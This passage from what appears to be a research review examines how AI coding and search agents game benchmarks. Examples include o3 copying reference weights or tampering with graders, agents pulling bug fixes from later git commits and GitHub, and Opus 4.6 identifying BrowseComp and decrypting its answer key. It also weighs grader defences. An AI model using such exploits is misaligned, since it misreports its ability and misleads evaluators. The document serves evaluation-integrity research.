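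These were tests, so o3 gained no reward from its scores. METR treats the behaviour as evidence of what the model had learned in training. It does not think o3 misunderstood the tasks, at least not in every case. After o3 produced one hacking plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

### Copied weights and added warnings

In the task that o3 hacked in every run, the agent starts with a script that fine-tunes a language model, or trains an existing model further on new data. The agent has to make the script run faster without changing its result. To check the result, the grader adds up the absolute differences between the new model's weights and those of a reference model, and accepts a total below 5.3. The score depends only on the running time. A script that copies the reference weights has a difference of zero and needs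 no training. According to METR, o3 computed the answer in advance and stored it so that the script would appear very fast.

METR tested whether instructions would help. It ran the task 20 times with each of five prompts and recorded how often o3's first response included a plan to hack.

| Addition to the prompt | Share of runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
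| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
| The script will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs per prompt, the difference between 80% and 70% is two runs, so the table gives no good evidence that any of these additions worked.

A participant in a course run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, repeated the experiment on a small scale using a later port of the task. A language model judged each transcript and classified all ten of o3's runs with the original prompt as hacking. Telling o3 that it could not just copy the reference model made no difference, and neither did a much longer prompt with the same rule. The participant then noticed that o3 sometimes treated the task as a competition, and added a warning that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification. Hacking fell to three runs out of ten. When the participant instead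 rewrote the task as a casual request from a colleague, the hacking returned.

Chance alone would rarely produce a drop from ten to three, so the threat probably had an effect, but its size is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for three out of ten runs is about 7% to 65%, and the experiment covered one model, one task and one automated judge. The disqualification threat was also the most successful of several wordings, and picking the best result tends to overstate the effect. The threat left the reference weights accessible, and o3 still hacked in some runs. This agrees with a larger study, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), where such measures reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

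### Closing the routes to the reference

Four changes to a kernel grader would each block some of these exploits.

| Exploit | Compute the reference after the kernel runs | Run the kernel in a separate process | Overwrite freed memory | Use fresh inputs for every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover answer in reused memory | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Open |
| Search of the call stack | Blocked | Blocked | Open | Open |
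| Output saved from an earlier run | Open | Open | Open | Blocked |
| Altered clock or comparison | Open | Blocked if the grader does the timing | Open | Open |

Computing the reference last is the easiest change, since it only reorders two steps, and it leaves no answer to find while the kernel runs. But graders run a kernel many times. Lange and colleagues, for example, averaged 2,000 timed runs after 25 warm-up runs. If the grader reuses the same input, the reference from the first check may still be in memory during later runs, or the kernel can save its own first output and return that. The grader therefore also needs to use new inputs and check the outputs of timed runs, since a kernel could otherwise do the computation during the check and skip it during the timed runs.

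Running the kernel in a separate process guards against the widest range of exploits. The grader sends the input to that process, which runs the kernel and returns only numbers. The grader's variables are not on that process's call stack, and o3's equality trick fails because the grader compares the results with its own, unaltered code. For this protection to work, the second process should run under a user account that cannot read the grader's files or memory, and the GPU driver must wipe memory before another process can use it.

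The second process is hard to time reliably. If it measures its own running time, the agent's code can still interfere with the clock. If the grader measures from outside, it also counts the time needed to pass messages. KernelBench's maintainers have since made this overhead matter less by enlarging the problems, although their aim was to measure speed better. The operation that used to take 0.013 milliseconds now takes 6.97. An overhead of 0.1 milliseconds would be almost eight times the old running time but only 1.4% of the new one.

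Overwriting freed memory stops a kernel from picking up an answer left there, but the grader could not have erased the reference answer that o3 found, because it was still in use. Wafer, a company that works on automated kernel writing, uses a weaker version of this remedy. It empties PyTorch's store of reusable memory between timed runs, which makes old data less likely to turn up in a new output but does not necessarily erase it. Wafer also runs each kernel repeatedly and rejects any whose outputs differ between runs by even one bit. That check caught a kernel that read whatever lay past the end of its allotted memory. It would miss a kernel that picked up the correct answer from old memory every time, because its outputs would all match.

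Fresh inputs defeat saved and hard-coded outputs but not leaks from memory, because the grader computes a reference answer for each new input and that answer is just as exposed. They also don't help with the softmax task, where one constant is correct for every input, so that task has to be removed or redesigned. For the fine-tuning script, the grader could use training data the agent has never seen, so that weights saved beforehand would no longer match. The grader would then have to run the slow original script at least once on the new data to get reference weights, and keep them out of the agent's reach.

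*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) restricts access differently, by letting agents edit only the kernel while the grader, the data and the reference implementation stay fixed. This prevents an agent from rewriting the grader's files, but it would not by itself have stopped o3's kernel, which did its searching and tampering from inside the code o3 was supposed to write. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study of three frontier models, instead scores programs on held-out tasks as well as on the ones the agent can use for feedback. If a program improves only on the visible tasks, the agent has probably exploited something specific to them. Like testing on fresh inputs, this catches memorised outputs but not an exploit of the grader that works on every task.

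High scores on kernel benchmarks remain hard to interpret without these details. *CUDA Agent* (2026) reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning passed 98.8% of KernelBench's tasks and beat PyTorch's compiler on 96.8%. Two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, passed more than 91% but beat the compiler on only 66 to 69%. The trained model beat the compiler on every task at the middle difficulty level. Lange and colleagues had listed about 70 of the 100 tasks at that level as flawed, so unless the tasks have changed, part of the model's advantage there may come from slow baselines.

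## Bug fixes copied from repository history and public code sites

SWE-bench and the many benchmarks and training sets modelled on it consist of coding tasks from real software projects. A kernel grader computes its reference answer just before using it, but the reference answer to one of these tasks is often years old. A programmer wrote it, the project adopted it, and anyone can read it online.

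To build a bug-fixing task, a researcher searches GitHub, a public site where projects share code, for a bug report (an "issue") that led to a proposed fix (a "pull request"). In *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, the CodeArts Model Team (2026) keeps only bug fixes that have a traceable link between the issue and the pull request and informative changes to both the code and its tests. Before accepting a task, the team checks that the old version runs, that the hidden tests taken from the pull request fail on it, and that the original fix makes them pass.

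*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also requires the agent's version to keep passing the tests that the old code passed. A copy of the original fix gets full marks, because the builder has already removed any task where that fix would fail a required test.

The benchmark SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 Python projects. SWE-Bench Pro, from Scale AI, has 731 harder public tasks in four programming languages. SWE-bench Multilingual also includes tasks in languages other than Python.

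### Later commits in an old copy

Most projects keep their history in Git, which saves each version as a commit that records what changed and usually includes a short message explaining why. A hidden folder named .git holds all the commits, and branches and tags are names that point to particular ones. When the builder of a task goes back to the base commit, Git changes the visible files to match that version but keeps the later commits in the .git folder. If someone downloads a project in 2025 to recreate a bug from 2021, the copy also contains four years of later work, including the fix.

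An agent needs only ordinary commands to find a bug fix in a repository's history. `git log` lists commits, and with `--all` it covers every branch and tag, not just the history leading up to the current version. `git show` prints what a commit changed. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) reproduces a run on a SWE-Bench Pro task from Ansible, a tool for managing servers. The agent searched all the commits for the name of the function it had to repair, found a later one that dealt with the same problem, and printed the complete change. The agent described this as looking for "a reference implementation".

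Jacob Kahn, a researcher at Meta, reported the flaw on SWE-bench's public repository in September 2025. According to Jain in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, the maintainers then removed the future commit history from their environment images, the saved snapshots that each run starts from, and did further cleaning in early 2026.

That repair did not reach copies that people had already downloaded, or other benchmarks built in the same way. Cursor, the company where Jain works, was still using older images when it ran the audit described below. Adams and colleagues found the same leak in SWE-Bench Pro, where someone had already reported it in 2025, and in Multi-SWE-bench. SWE-PolyBench had fixed its published images but not the code that generates them, so building new images would have brought the leak back. SWE-bench Multilingual had removed the other branches but left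 tags that could still lead to a solution.

### Poolside's weekend jump

Poolside, a company that develops coding models, discovered the leak while training its Laguna M.1 model by reinforcement learning. Over one weekend, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20%, to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Adams and colleagues became suspicious because its results on other benchmarks showed no such jump, and they found that the agent had been taking fixes from the unpruned Git history. The sudden rise is consistent with training having made a rare behavior common, but they do not report what share of runs used the history before and after the weekend.

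Poolside pruned everything outside the current branch from its images. When its staff read more runs, they found agents looking for the same fixes elsewhere. One agent tried to download the public repository of Django, a web framework, and search its commits for the feature the agent had to repair. Blocking GitHub would prevent this, but the software that set up the agent and ran the tests also needed GitHub to install other packages, and agents had good reasons to go there, such as reading the source code of a library the project depended on. Poolside still found the block effective for SWE-bench-style tasks.

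Even with GitHub blocked, agents searched package registries (public stores of released software), web archives and Bitbucket, another code-hosting site. One agent tried to download a release of Astropy, an astronomy library, to read the file it was supposed to fix. Its stated reason was to get a version from before the recent changes.

These searches look like displacement, but the evidence is incomplete. The Django and Astropy commands both ended in errors, so they show only that agents tried to find a fix. Both come from SWE-bench Verified, whereas the weekend jump was on SWE-Bench Pro. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that some attempts failed, and they give no counts from before and after each repair. Agents may have been searching GitHub all along, and Poolside may have noticed only after the easier route was gone.

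The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, found agents using both the repository history and the network to get bug fixes when it prepared SWE-Bench Pro for its public dashboard. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a remedy that gives the agent a new repository with a single commit and blocks five GitHub addresses. The remedy moves the original history to an obscure folder inside the same container (the isolated copy of the environment in which a run takes place), and the test script restores it for scoring. An agent that searched the whole file system might still find the history, and CAIS warns that more powerful models may find ways around these measures.

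### Cursor's audit

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in agents. Jain used a language model to audit 731 SWE-Bench Pro runs by Opus 4.8 Max, which is Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. For each run, the auditor received the problem and a record of everything the agent did, but not whether the run passed. It labeled each run by whether the agent had retrieved the known fix or worked out its own, and it labeled 63% of the successful runs as retrieved.

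In 57% of all runs, the agent found the accepted pull request or the corrected file online and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the local repository history. One agent found a web page that displayed a task's hidden tests and the reference answer. Another obtained the hidden test files and wrote the exact error message they checked for into its code.

Some agents inferred from their surroundings that a fix must exist. In a Multilingual task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing tool, the agent tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq, which was newer than the fix and worked correctly. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and began searching for the solution. Pruning the repository history and blocking web access do not remove this kind of clue, although they may prevent the agent from finding the fix.

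Cursor then reran the benchmarks in a stricter environment. It deleted the .git folder, started a new repository with one commit, and restored the original history only for scoring. It also blocked network access except to an approved list of package registries, from which agents could install software.

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% → 73.0% | 91.2% → 82.0% |
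| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% → 54.0% | 79.2% → 71.6% |
| Opus 4.6 Max | changed by less than 1 point | 76.3% → 76.1% |

*Scores in Cursor's standard environment and then in its stricter one.*

Opus 4.8 Max often looked up fixes that it could have worked out itself. It scored 87.1%, solving about 637 of the 731 tasks, and retrieved the fix in 63% of those, or roughly 400. In the stricter environment, its score fell by 14.1 points, or about 103 tasks. Even if it had copied the fix in all 103, it could still solve about three quarters of the roughly 400 tasks without copying.

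The fall in scores may overstate copying, because an agent without the web also loses manuals, explanations of error messages and discussions of similar bugs. Some of the 103 lost successes may have depended on this legitimate help. The stricter scores may also still include some copying, because Cursor left the package registries open, and a later release of a package can contain the fix. Poolside had seen agents look for solutions in registries. Jain calls the network restriction a best-effort control.

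Cursor also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because it sells Composer, a competitor to the Anthropic models it tested. But Composer 2.5's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell more than that of any other model in the study, and it went from trailing Opus 4.8 Max by 12.4 points to trailing it by 19. One of Jain's examples shows Composer finding the fixing commit and applying it with a single Git command. These results make it unlikely that Cursor designed the comparison to flatter its own model. Cursor does, however, benefit from Jain's preference for benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench, which outsiders cannot easily check.

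Jain also argues that newer models hack far more than older ones. This can distort comparisons between models. On Multilingual, Opus 4.8 Max beats Opus 4.6 Max by 14.8 points in the standard environment but by 6 in the stricter one, so about 60% of the apparent improvement disappears. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lost between 1 and 4 points in the stricter environment, depending on the effort setting. Jain notes that the size of these gaps also depends on the prompt. Attempts to hack increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping.

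### The same tasks without the later commits

Cursor restricted access to the history and most of the network together, so its scores reflect the combined effect. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, tested the effect of the history alone. They ran models at Amazon Web Services on two versions of SWE-Bench Pro, both without internet access. One used the public containers as released. For the other, they removed the later commits and other branches but kept the working files unchanged and the history up to the base commit.

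| Model | Original containers | Cleaned containers | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% | −14.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | −6.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | −3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | −3.3 |
| Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 53.7% | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.5% | 55.9% | −0.6 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 50.2% | 50.1% | −0.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | +0.5 |

*A selection of the models that Gupta and colleagues tested.*

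Each model tried each task five times on the original containers, which gives most of those scores a margin of error of about 1.6 points. The four largest falls are too big to be noise, but the others could be ordinary variation between runs. So every model had access to the same leak, but only some made much use of it. The paper's summary puts the inflation at up to 6.9 points, but that figure leaves out the paper's result for Qwen3-Coder Next. After cleaning, that model scored close to the 44.3% its developer reports.

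Gupta and colleagues also looked for direct evidence of copying by counting successful runs in which the agent displayed the exact commit that fixed the bug. For Opus 4.6, this happened on 4.7% of all tasks, less than its fall of 6.9 points. The count misses agents that found the fix by another route, such as a later commit containing the same change. For GPT-5.4, the count was 5.3%, more than its fall of 3.3 points, so some of those successes evidently did not depend on seeing the fix.

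A short addition to the prompt could make a model start using later commits. Qwen3.5 27B scored about 47% with or without them, so it was hardly using them. When the researchers told it to read a file's history before editing the file, its score in the original containers rose to 55.5%. With the same instruction, Qwen3.6 27B rose from 51.4% to 66.8%. Some of these gains probably came from legitimate use of the history, because earlier commits can explain why the code looks as it does. Giving the same instruction in the cleaned containers would help separate this from copied fixes, but the published comparison has no such condition.

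The results for Opus 4.6 conflict with Cursor's. Removing the later commits lowered its score by 6.9 points in this test, but by less than 1 point when Cursor removed all the history and most network access. CAIS measured 56.7% for the same model, apparently with its own fixes in place, which is closer to this test's score with the later commits than without them. The three groups gave the model different tools and prompts, which may explain the disagreement, but nobody has tested that. The disagreement weakens Cursor's use of Opus 4.6 as an example of a model that did not copy.

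The broader claim about newer models still has some support. In the table above, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all lost more than their predecessors. Opus 4.8 also fits the claim, since Gupta and colleagues measured 68.5% for it with the original containers but no internet, far below the 87.1% that Cursor recorded with web access. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but the gap is consistent with Cursor's finding that this model took most of its fixes from the web.

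*SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a September 2026 paper by Zheng, Shang and colleagues, tries to block every route to the answers at once. According to Daniel Vaughan's blog post of the same name, the researchers removed the repository history, hid files related to the answers, blocked code-hosting sites and disguised each task's identity. The score of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, fell from 78.8% to 57.3%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell only from 50.0% to 49.1%. Before these changes, GLM-5.2 had opened local answer files in 103 tasks and obtained answers over the network in 49. These figures are second-hand, but they show the same unevenness as the Amazon test, where a leak made a large difference to some models and almost none to others.

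Cleaning the repository history may not be enough if the answer is also in another local folder. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) recreated a mistake from an early version of their own test system. The agent could read a folder that held both the build instructions it needed and the original fix. It opened the folder straight away, found the fix and made identical changes. The researchers now copy only the files an agent may see into a separate folder and keep the rest in the grader's container.

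### A model that gained nothing from the history

Song and colleagues trained SWE-Master first by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate successful runs by other models, and then by reinforcement learning. In both stages, any attempt to use git log or git show returned a message saying that the command was not allowed. In the final test on SWE-bench Verified, they compared scores with the commands blocked and with them available, and found the opposite of what these leaks would predict.

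The fine-tuned model solved 57.8% of the tasks with the commands blocked and 57.0% with them available. After reinforcement learning, it solved 61.4% with them blocked and 58.4% with them available. Song and colleagues suggest that the model was worse at this sort of copying than at solving the tasks because it had never practised copying. If they are right, a model trained with a leak closed would not be ready to exploit the same leak if it reappeared later.

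But this result is weak evidence. The larger difference is only 15 tasks out of 500, which ordinary variation between runs could produce. In runs where the researchers found that the model had tried to use the history to cheat, the fine-tuned model solved the task 29 times out of 51 and the final model 16 times out of 28. Both rates are about 57%, close to the models' overall scores. An agent that had found and copied the original fix would have succeeded much more often, so most of these attempts probably failed to find it. If the researchers' copies did not contain the later commits, the commands would have revealed little, and that would explain the result even if the model's lack of practice played no part.

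The message blocked two commands by name but, unlike deleting the commits, left the information in place, and Git has other commands that can display old changes. The CodeArts Model Team uses a similar rule. Where it cannot disable the two commands, it searches the record of each run afterwards and marks a successful run as failed if either command appears. This also fails an agent that read an old commit to understand the code and then wrote its own fix.

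### Whether looking up a fix is cheating

Some of the copying in these studies resembles what professional programmers do every day when they read a project's history and search the web. Le and colleagues describe an agent working on a bug in bluemonday, a program that removes dangerous code from web pages. According to the task description, the bug was a return of an earlier one, issue 56. The agent searched the history for issue 56, found a commit with the change it needed, and followed it almost line by line. The researchers call this "not malicious" and say a developer with the same task would have done the same.

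They still count it as a leak, because the benchmark was supposed to test whether the agent could repair the bug. The commit also seems to have been an earlier repair, not the later fix for this bug, so removing only the later commits, as Poolside and the Amazon researchers did, would leave it in place. Cursor, CAIS, and Le and colleagues in their normal set-up start from a single commit, which removes that commit but also the history that a maintainer would use.

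Poolside's example is harder to classify. A task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, involved path tracing, which produces images by following rays of light. The agent looked for similar problems and found smallpt, a small path-tracing program, on its author's website. Smallpt had inspired the task, but the designers had not copied it directly. Adams and colleagues do not dismiss the agent's approach as cheating, because recognising that a new problem resembles a solved one is an important engineering skill.

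The case for calling a lookup cheating is strongest when the agent uses something that did not exist when the bug was reported. In the Ansible run, the agent copied a commit made after the version it was working on. The programmer who first fixed the bug could not have done that, and neither could anyone facing an unsolved bug today. A high score obtained this way is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would handle an unsolved bug. By this standard, following an old repair in bluemonday or learning from smallpt is legitimate, but copying the merged pull request is not.

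Later fixes are harder to hide on the web than in a repository. A test builder can remove every commit after a given date, but a search engine returns today's pages. Le and colleagues gave an agent web access and asked it to repair a flaw in xz, a compression package. Its first four actions were web requests, and the fourth fetched the original patch. They conclude that web tools should be off by default in tests based on past bugs. The CodeArts Model Team also turns them off, but acknowledges that the agent then can't open the links and images in some issues. The right network rule also varies by task, and no such rule removes a fix the model memorized during training.

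Better tests would not expose the copying. Many benchmarks would count most of the bugs in Le and colleagues' collection as fixed once a known harmful input no longer crashed the program. The researchers added tests taken from the original developers' fixes, to check that a repair does what those developers intended. In a separate experiment without these lookups, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped the crash in 85% of cases but passed the developers' tests in only 48%. The agents that found the earlier repair in bluemonday and the patch for xz stopped the crash and passed the developers' tests. A copied fix is especially likely to pass these stricter tests because the same developers wrote both.

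Judging an agent's conduct also depends on what it was told. The usual prompt asks it to resolve an issue and does not mention the history or the web, so an agent that looks there has broken no stated rule. Poolside added an instruction not to use online solutions to the specific task or copy from other branches, tags or logs. In early tests on a version of its model that was especially prone to hacking, the hacking became less frequent but did not stop. Adams and colleagues still consider the instruction useful, because an unclear request no longer excuses an agent that copies, and they think it is fair to penalise that agent.

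Even if the agent did nothing wrong by looking up a fix, however, doing so changes what a benchmark score measures. Jain accepts that some evaluations should include the web and the full history, because using them well is part of the job, and asks only that the people running a test choose what they want to measure and report the set-up. A retrieved fix can count as a success if the test measures how well an agent uses everything available to a working programmer, but the agent must not have access to the fix if the test is meant to predict how it will handle a bug that nobody has fixed. Tasks from private projects can serve both aims, because the agent can search the web without finding a published solution, as long as the builder has also removed the later commits from the local copy.

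## Test answers found on the open web

Cutting network access closes the largest leak channel for bug-fixing tasks, and most coding agents can work offline. But agents whose task is to search the web need network access, and the web holds a great deal of test material. Researchers publish benchmarks so that others can run them, other people repost the files, and papers and forums quote questions with their answers.

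A leak is also harder to define in this setting, because the agent is supposed to find the answer on the web. Suppose a question asks for the name of a bridge that opened in the 1930s, in a town with a certain football club, and was built by an engineer who had once trained as a priest. The agent is allowed to work out which town fits and then read a local history that names the bridge, but not to read a file that pairs this exact question with its answer. The designer therefore has to hide the pairing but leave the facts in place.

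### Ordinary leaks

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "search-time contamination" for cases where an agent's search returns a source containing the test question, or something very close to it, along with the answer. Han and colleagues, who work at Scale AI, ran search agents on three public benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert-level questions), GPQA (graduate-level science) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the benchmark with its answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents often acknowledged this in their written reasoning.

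When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. CAISI mentions this result in *Background*, part of its guidance on cheating, but doesn't say that it applies only to those questions. The effect on a whole benchmark is much smaller, since a fall of 15 percentage points on 3% of the questions lowers the total score by less than half a point.

Han and colleagues regard their count as incomplete. Their detector looked only for web addresses that contained "huggingface" and the benchmark's name, so it missed copies on other sites or under other names. It could also overcount, because a matching address does not prove that the agent saw an answer. For example, the questions and answers may be in separate files.

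Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, used a language model to judge whether each page a research agent retrieved gave away the answer. They studied medical benchmarks, whose questions circulate widely on exam-preparation sites, and mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open model from Alibaba that records every search it makes. On one benchmark, where people had also labeled the cases, the judge detected 83% of the leaks with no false alarms.

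| Benchmark | Questions where the agent found the answer key | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 24% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU (medical) | 8% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 3% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 3% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (149 questions) | 2% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 1% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

*Results for Tongyi Deep Research. The first column of figures follows from the counts that Wang and colleagues give.*

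Search raised the score on every benchmark, and in some cases leaks can explain only a little of the gain. On MedXpertQA, search added about 300 correct answers, but the agent found a leaked answer for only 23 questions. On MedMCQA, by contrast, search added about 310 correct answers and the agent found leaked answers for 507 questions, so leaks could in principle account for the whole gain.

Wang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which seems too high. Their figure matches the gap between the agent's overall score (24.8%) and its score on questions whose search results included no benchmark-related address (20.8%). But the agent found the actual answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most 2 points. The comparison also assumes that questions with and without such addresses are equally hard. On MedMCQA, the agent scored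 higher on questions without them (90.2%) than it did overall, which suggests that the two groups differ in other ways.

An agent may find test answers online that it does not need. Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial system, visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It already scored 97% without web search and scored 99% with it, so these leaks raised its score by at most 2 points.

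### Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp

Turning search off is reasonable for most of these benchmarks, since they aren't meant to test it. That isn't an option for BrowseComp, because its 1,266 questions require the agent to find hard-to-locate facts on the live web.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes two set-ups. In the first, a single agent searched, read pages and ran code, using up to 10 million tokens (short pieces of text) per question. In the second, a coordinating agent with no tools of its own handed the research to a team of subagents. The multi-agent set-up originally scored 86.81%, and the best single-agent run scored 83.97%.

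On 6 March 2026, Anthropic corrected both scores after an improved detection system found cases that the first one had missed. Eleven of the multi-agent answers (0.87% of all questions) and three of the single-agent answers (0.24%) had come from what the company calls unintended solutions. The multi-agent set-up may have come across more leaks because it ran more searches. But the counts are small, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time if the two set-ups were equally prone to leaks.

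Nine of the eleven were ordinary leaks, in which a search turned up benchmark material. The Decoder, in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, reports that in the other two, the model failed to find the answer by normal searching and began to suspect that such an oddly specific question came from a test. It then worked out which test it was taking and obtained the answer key. The published key was encrypted, but everything needed to decrypt it was also public. The model confirmed the answer through an ordinary search in one case and submitted it directly in the other. Anthropic said it knew of no earlier case in which a model had identified its test this way without being told which benchmark it was.

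The model tried the same thing on 16 other questions and failed, because it could not read a file or get past a login. In four cases, it searched for the benchmark instead of the answer and never gave a usable answer. The strategy may have lost the model more correct answers than it gained, although the model might have failed those four questions anyway.

Nobody had told Opus 4.6 that benchmark material was off limits, and Anthropic does not treat the model's conduct as an alignment failure. The company is more concerned about how far a model might go to complete a long and difficult task.

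### A change of three questions

Anthropic added the leaked sources to its blocklist, the list of sites the agent may not visit, and reran the eleven multi-agent questions. Opus 4.6 got eight of them right, so its score fell by three questions, from 86.81% to 86.57%. The single-agent score also fell by three questions, to 83.73%, because Anthropic marked all three answers wrong without rerunning the questions.

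Marking an answer wrong assumes that the agent would have failed without the leak, whereas running the question again tests that assumption. If Anthropic had marked all eleven multi-agent answers wrong instead of rerunning the questions, the score would have fallen by 0.87 points to 85.94%, rather than by 0.24 points. The rerun gives a better estimate of what the model can do, but it takes more compute when each question can use millions of tokens.

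The rerun is fairly good evidence that leaks had little effect on this score. Even if the model would have missed all eleven questions without the leaks, its score would have dropped by less than a point. The rerun is much weaker evidence that Opus 4.6 did not need the leaks. Eight out of eleven is 73%, but with so few questions the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 94%. The published figures also don't show whether the eight included the two questions whose answer key the model obtained.

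The correction covers only the leaks that Anthropic detected, and others may remain. Anthropic's first detection system had missed all 14 of these cases. In February, the company had already lowered the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 53.1% to 53.0% after finding three more leaks there. For multi-agent BrowseComp, Anthropic reran only the flagged questions, so all the other answers still come from runs with the old blocklist.

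The small change in score also cannot be assumed to hold for other models. A weaker agent that solved only two of the eleven questions without help would have lost credit for the other nine, or 0.7 percentage points. Two successes in 1,266 questions hardly change a test score, but such successes could become more common if training rewarded them.

### Walkthroughs for hacking challenges

Agents have good reasons to go online during cybersecurity tests, even though web search is not the task itself. Cybench, for example, contains 40 challenges from past hacking competitions. The agent has to break into a system or examine files to recover a secret string, called the flag. Competitors often publish walkthroughs after a competition, and some include the flag.

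CAISI searched its old logs and found four Cybench runs in which a model had succeeded by finding a solution online, one by OpenAI's o3 and three by GPT-5. These made up at least 0.3% of the runs. In one, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for text in the format of a flag and submitted what it found. No other model had succeeded this way. CAISI notes that o3 and GPT-5 were among the newer and more capable models, but four cases are too few to establish a trend. CAISI found far more unsuccessful attempts at cheating. For instance, every model tried to guess a flag at least once, and no guess was right.

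CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* bases its advice about internet access on what agents use it for. In CAISI's logs, agents mostly installed software. On security tasks, they also read manuals and looked up numbers in FactorDB, a public database of factorizations that helps with some code-breaking problems. Because agents had looked up code online during SWE-bench Verified, CAISI decided to run its coding tests fully offline. For security tests, it allows software installation and access to an allowlist of approved sites. Unlike a blocklist, an allowlist also keeps out sites that nobody has thought about.

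CAISI also found faults in its own instructions. It had never told models not to look up Cybench flags. On another security benchmark, where agents had to exploit a known flaw, its instructions were too strict and banned looking up any further information about the flaw. Read literally, that rule would have stopped agents from inspecting the target program's source code, which human researchers normally do. The new rules allow agents to inspect the source code but forbid them from looking up published analyses and attack code.

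Rules of this kind need enforcement, because otherwise a model that follows them scores worse than one that ignores them. CAISI recommends that evaluators look for violations in the transcripts, the full records of what the agents did, and discard or fail the runs where they find them. Its own system uses several language models as reviewers, giving them each transcript and a list of known ways to cheat. At first the reviewers flagged too much, such as every internet search, so CAISI narrowed the criteria as people checked the results. The reviewers became more reliable when they also received the intended solution. But a solution file that helps a reviewer would help an agent just as much if it appeared online, so CAISI suggests that benchmark developers could share such files only on request.

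Reading transcripts also shows which leak channels agents use. Anthropic's correction depended on this, because the company had to find the eleven leaks before it could block them.

### Blocklists

A blocklist is easy to set up and leaves most of the web available, but it covers only sources that someone has already identified. Han and colleagues found signs of contamination from outside Hugging Face. They recommend combining several imperfect filters rather than relying on any single one, and reviewing the agents' transcripts to catch what gets through.

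Where the block is applied also matters. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic applied its blocklist to both the search tool and the tool that opens pages. Blocking only the pages would leave a gap, because previews in the search results can contain the answer. If the agent can also run code with network access, a filter on its search tools does not cover the connections its programs make, so CAISI describes blocking at the network level.

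A long blocklist also removes legitimate sources. Blocking Hugging Face does little harm on medical questions, but an agent might need the site to answer a question about the history of language models. Filtering by content would be more precise. The search tool could compare each page with the test question and withhold any page that contains a long matching passage. Han and colleagues propose such matching for audits, and Wang and colleagues used a version of it to detect leaked questions. A filter like this would miss translations and loose paraphrases, and it would sometimes withhold a legitimate page that the question quotes.

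### Encrypted and restricted answer files

Encryption keeps a benchmark's answers out of ordinary search results and makes them less likely to end up as readable text in training data. But developers who want anyone to be able to run the benchmark must also publish the means of decryption. Encryption was enough while the main danger was accidental exposure. In August 2025, Han and colleagues warned that more capable agents might get around simple encryption, and Opus 4.6 did so within about seven months.

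Requiring a login is a somewhat better barrier, and it stopped some of Opus 4.6's attempts, but it fails when someone reposts the file without one. The publishers of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA had restricted access to their datasets on Hugging Face, and the leaks that Han and colleagues found came from unrestricted copies made by other people. Some of those people had also removed the canary string, a distinctive piece of text that benchmark authors include so that developers can find the file and keep it out of training data. Han and colleagues asked for several copies of Humanity's Last Exam to be removed or restricted.

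Benchmark authors could keep the answer key private. Evaluators would send the agent's answers to the authors' server, which would return only a score. The agent would have no answer file to find, but outsiders could no longer check the reference answers for mistakes, and everyone would depend on the authors to keep the server running. Answers could still leak, because evaluators and agents see the questions, and anyone who solves one can post the answer.

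### Offline copies of the web

Wang and colleagues recommend having every agent search the same closed collection of sources. This makes comparisons fairer, because differences in score can no longer come from different search engines, and it lets later researchers repeat the test with the same pages. For a benchmark like BrowseComp, a copy of the web made just before the questions came out would contain the facts needed to answer them but not the published question-and-answer pairs.

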